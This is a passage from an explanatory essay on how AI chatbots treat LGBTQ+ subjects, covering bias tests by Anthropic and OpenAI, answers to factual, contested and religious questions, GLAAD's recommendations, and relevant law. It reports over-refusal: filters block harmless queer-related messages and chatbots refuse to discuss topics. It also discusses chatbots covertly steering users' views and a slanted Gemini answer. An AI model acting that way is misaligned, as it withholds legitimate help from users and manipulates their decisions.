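The overall score is also a poor measure of how a model handles LGBTQ+ subjects. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, an average of nine pairs per topic, so a model that failed all nine pairs on transgender rights would lose only about 0.7 percentage points. And comparing two answers can't reveal a slant that both share, such as the legal and medical framing that QueerAF found.

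OpenAI took a different approach a month earlier. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The topics included gender roles and parenting. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

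- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The results for charged questions matter most here, because a parent who has just argued with a gay child is unlikely to write in neutral language.

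OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most of those responses concern things like recipes, code and homework. If only one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10% of political responses could show bias. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, and it focused on American English.

Neither company measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind, so these tests address only the first of the five steps. They can still be used to compare models. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so anyone could add pairs about gay parents, school toilets or religious teaching and report those results separately.

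### Three kinds of question

Even-handedness is a good standard only for some questions. A chatbot that gave equal space to both sides on whether conversion practices work would pass a test of balance but mislead the user. Anthropic allows for this in its rule by asking for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking. Deciding which questions lack consensus is difficult, but it helps to separate settled facts from contested policy and from religious or moral doctrine.

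Some questions have settled factual answers. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot, "Could therapy make my son straight?" An accurate answer is that no good evidence shows it could, that major medical organisations condemn attempts to do so, and that young people whose parents tried to change them report far more suicide attempts. The chatbot should not list conversion therapy as an option that some families explore. It can still be fair to the mother by acknowledging her worry, not assuming she is hostile, and suggesting a counsellor who would help the family talk without trying to change her son. If she is religious, it can mention that some clergy also offer this kind of support.

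The question "Should transgender women compete in women's sport?" is partly factual. Male puberty gives athletes large average advantages in many sports, and lowering testosterone afterwards reduces some of them, but researchers have studied few transgender athletes directly. An accurate answer would say this and explain that people weigh fairness, safety and inclusion differently, and that rules differ. World Athletics, for example, has barred transgender women who went through male puberty from women's events at its international competitions since 2023. The chatbot could then give the best case for each side, without choosing between them, and ask which sport and level the user has in mind, because someone who favours exclusion from an Olympic final may not favour it for a primary school's sports day.

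Whether it is a sin to be gay is a question of religious doctrine, which research cannot settle. A chatbot can report what different traditions teach. The Catholic Church teaches that same-sex acts are sinful but that the inclination itself is not. Most traditional Islamic scholars forbid the acts, while some Protestant churches and Jewish movements bless or marry same-sex couples. If the user's tradition is unclear, the chatbot should ask which one they belong to. It would be inaccurate to tell a Catholic, even out of kindness, that the Church has no objection to gay relationships, or to tell a gay Christian that all churches condemn them.

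Many real questions mix these kinds. When Maureen asks whether the school's toilet rule is normal, she may want to know what other schools do, what the law requires, whether the rule is fair, or how to object to it. Gemini told her what other schools do and advised her against objecting. It could have given a better answer by explaining what the law requires and where that is uncertain, noting that people disagree about the rule, and telling her how to raise a concern if she had one.

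People also disagree about which kind a question belongs to. GLAAD objects to AI systems that treat equal rights as "controversial". Its critics would reply that a right can be law and still be morally disputed. Appeals to experts don't always resolve this, because experts can be wrong about facts and have no special authority over values. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a chatbot that followed medical consensus in 1965 would have told gay people they were ill. It is safer for a chatbot to explain the evidence and how strong it is than to rely on who endorses it.

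### GLAAD's recommendations and the objections to them

In *Build for Everyone*, GLAAD made five recommendations to AI companies:

- represent LGBTQ people accurately in training data and in post-training
- check that AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, do not discriminate
- keep human reviewers in charge of moderating content
- stop systems from guessing or tracking people's sexual orientation or gender identity
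- work with researchers and LGBTQ organisations, giving researchers access to data and paying outside experts fairly

The recommendation on agents addresses discrimination that could occur without any change in users' beliefs. For example, an agent that screens tenants or searches for flats could leave out same-sex couples. Researchers can test for this fairly easily by sending an agent pairs of applications that differ only in the sex of the applicant's partner, much as Tilcsik did with employers.

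GLAAD's detailed recommendations are milder than its slogan about neutrality, though critics such as Segrest accuse it of wanting censorship. In them, GLAAD asks for accurate information, a range of human perspectives, and moderation that doesn't restrict legitimate speech. It does not ask for chatbots to tell believers that their religion is wrong.

A more practical objection is that "inclusive" representation is hard to measure. GLAAD gives no target that a company could use to show it had succeeded, and a company could satisfy GLAAD while giving poor answers to religious users. GLAAD also has an interest in the recommendation that companies consult and pay experts, because it offers companies such guidance itself. Consulting GLAAD alone would not settle what counts as fair. Companies could ask LGBTQ+ and religious groups to review the same answers, then check any factual complaints against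 the evidence and publish any remaining disagreements.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review its models' behaviour on value-sensitive questions. It then changed or clarified parts of its Model Spec where it differed from their preferences, though it did not adopt every proposed change. Such consultation is useful for finding out which answers offend people, but a majority vote would be a poor way to decide how a chatbot should treat a minority, particularly in countries where gay relationships are illegal.

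The two sides have more in common than their language suggests. Axios notes that the problems GLAAD raises extend to other minorities and to groups out of political favour. In some places, those groups could include conservative religious believers, who also have reason to want companies to test for bias and explain their rules.

### When filters block the wrong people

Attempts to remove hostility can also make LGBTQ+ people less visible. QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026) reports that automated moderation flags or blocks queer terms, images and sexual-health information. Some systems block the word "queer" because of its history as a slur, although many people now use it to describe themselves. QueerAF gives no figures for how often this happens.

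An invented example shows how even a fairly accurate filter can do this. Suppose people send 100,000 messages containing the word "queer", of which 1,000 are hateful. The filter catches 90% of the hateful messages and wrongly blocks 5% of the others:

Hateful messages blocked: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Harmless messages blocked: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

About 85% of the blocked messages would be harmless. Their senders would mostly be LGBTQ+ people and those writing to or about them, because they use the word most. A teenager asking about safe sex might get no answer, and so might someone who quotes an insult to ask how to report it.

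Many LGBTQ+ people want moderation despite these errors. In a 2025 survey by LGBT Tech, which GLAAD cites, 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about bias in AI content moderation, but 65% hoped that better AI moderation tools would help protect them. Judging a whole message in context works better than blocking individual words, and language models do this much better than older filters. GLAAD still wants a person to make the final decision where harm is possible.

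Refusing to discuss a subject also disadvantages religious users. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's 2025 rules as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Students should be able to get the strongest traditional argument against same-sex marriage, as well as the strongest argument for it. They can then criticise what they read. Neither argument needs to include false claims or contempt for anyone.

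### Is steering people towards acceptance also influence?

A chatbot influences users whether it nudges them towards or away from accepting LGBTQ+ people. Someone who would object to a company covertly using persuasive techniques to promote a traditional view of marriage should also be uneasy about a company covertly using them to promote acceptance, even if they think acceptance is right.

The usual reply is that a chatbot can't avoid influencing users. If it tells a worried father that his parenting didn't make his son gay, he may become more accepting, and it would be absurd to withhold that fact to avoid changing his attitude. This reply justifies answering his question accurately, but not adding a case for same-sex marriage when he hasn't asked about it.

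OpenAI's new Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, allows the model to point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email. But the model should not treat its own prediction of what the user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has ..."

A chatbot advising the father who sent his daughter and her girlfriend home from a birthday party could ask how his daughter might have understood it, and mention that rejection by a family can do lasting harm. It could also take his reasons seriously and leave the decision to him. Only validating his anger would leave out information he needs, while a lecture on tolerance might make him stop listening. The information about harm is accurate and relevant. Some religious parents will still feel that mentioning it is a form of pressure, but they would probably want a chatbot to mention comparable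 risks in any other decision about their child.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban also covers harm to people other than the person manipulated, so in principle it could protect a gay teenager whose parent a chatbot had manipulated. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

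The ban probably wouldn't cover most of the influence described so far. A slanted answer like the one Maureen got involves no deliberate manipulation, and ordinary persuasion is lawful. It would also be hard to prove that a conversation caused a particular decision. The Act doesn't apply in England, where Maureen lives. It separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirement since August 2026.

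Hate-speech laws cover much less of what chatbots do. In England and Wales, the offence of stirring up hatred on grounds of sexual orientation requires threatening words or behaviour and an intention to stir up that hatred. Legislators wrote it for human speakers, and a polite but misleading answer would meet neither condition. The EU's common rules on criminal hate speech cover race, religion and ethnic origin but not sexual orientation or gender identity, although many member states go further. In the United States, the Constitution protects most hateful speech, with exceptions such as threats and incitement to imminent violence.

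US federal policy has focused on the opposite worry, that chatbots lean left. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It lists "transgenderism," critical race theory and unconscious bias among the concepts it objects to. Singling out one side's ideas is an odd way to define neutrality, though a conservative might see it as restoring balance. Developers may still let a model express ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them.

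The order applies only to what the government buys, so it doesn't stop companies from selling the public a chatbot that supports transgender people. It could still affect the chatbots the public uses, because companies often sell versions of the same model to both the government and the public. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its even-handedness test as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't show that the campaign caused the test, because Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025.

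GLAAD wants more regulation of AI, but it warns lawmakers about recent federal actions against LGBTQ people. It cites a judge's finding that a Federal Trade Commission investigation into care for transgender youth was retaliatory. A regulator with the power to decide which answers are biased could use that power against either side, depending on who was in office. Rules that require companies to publish their tests and disclose operators' instructions would be harder to misuse this way.

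Discrimination law applies to what people do, regardless of what influenced their beliefs. Under Britain's Equality Act, a landlord who turns down a couple because they are gay is generally breaking the law, even if a chatbot gave him the justification. In the United States, legal protection depends more on the state for tenants than for employees. The law does little about a parent who rejects an LGBTQ+ child. If a couple's case against a landlord reaches court, his conversation with the chatbot might be the best evidence of why he turned them down.
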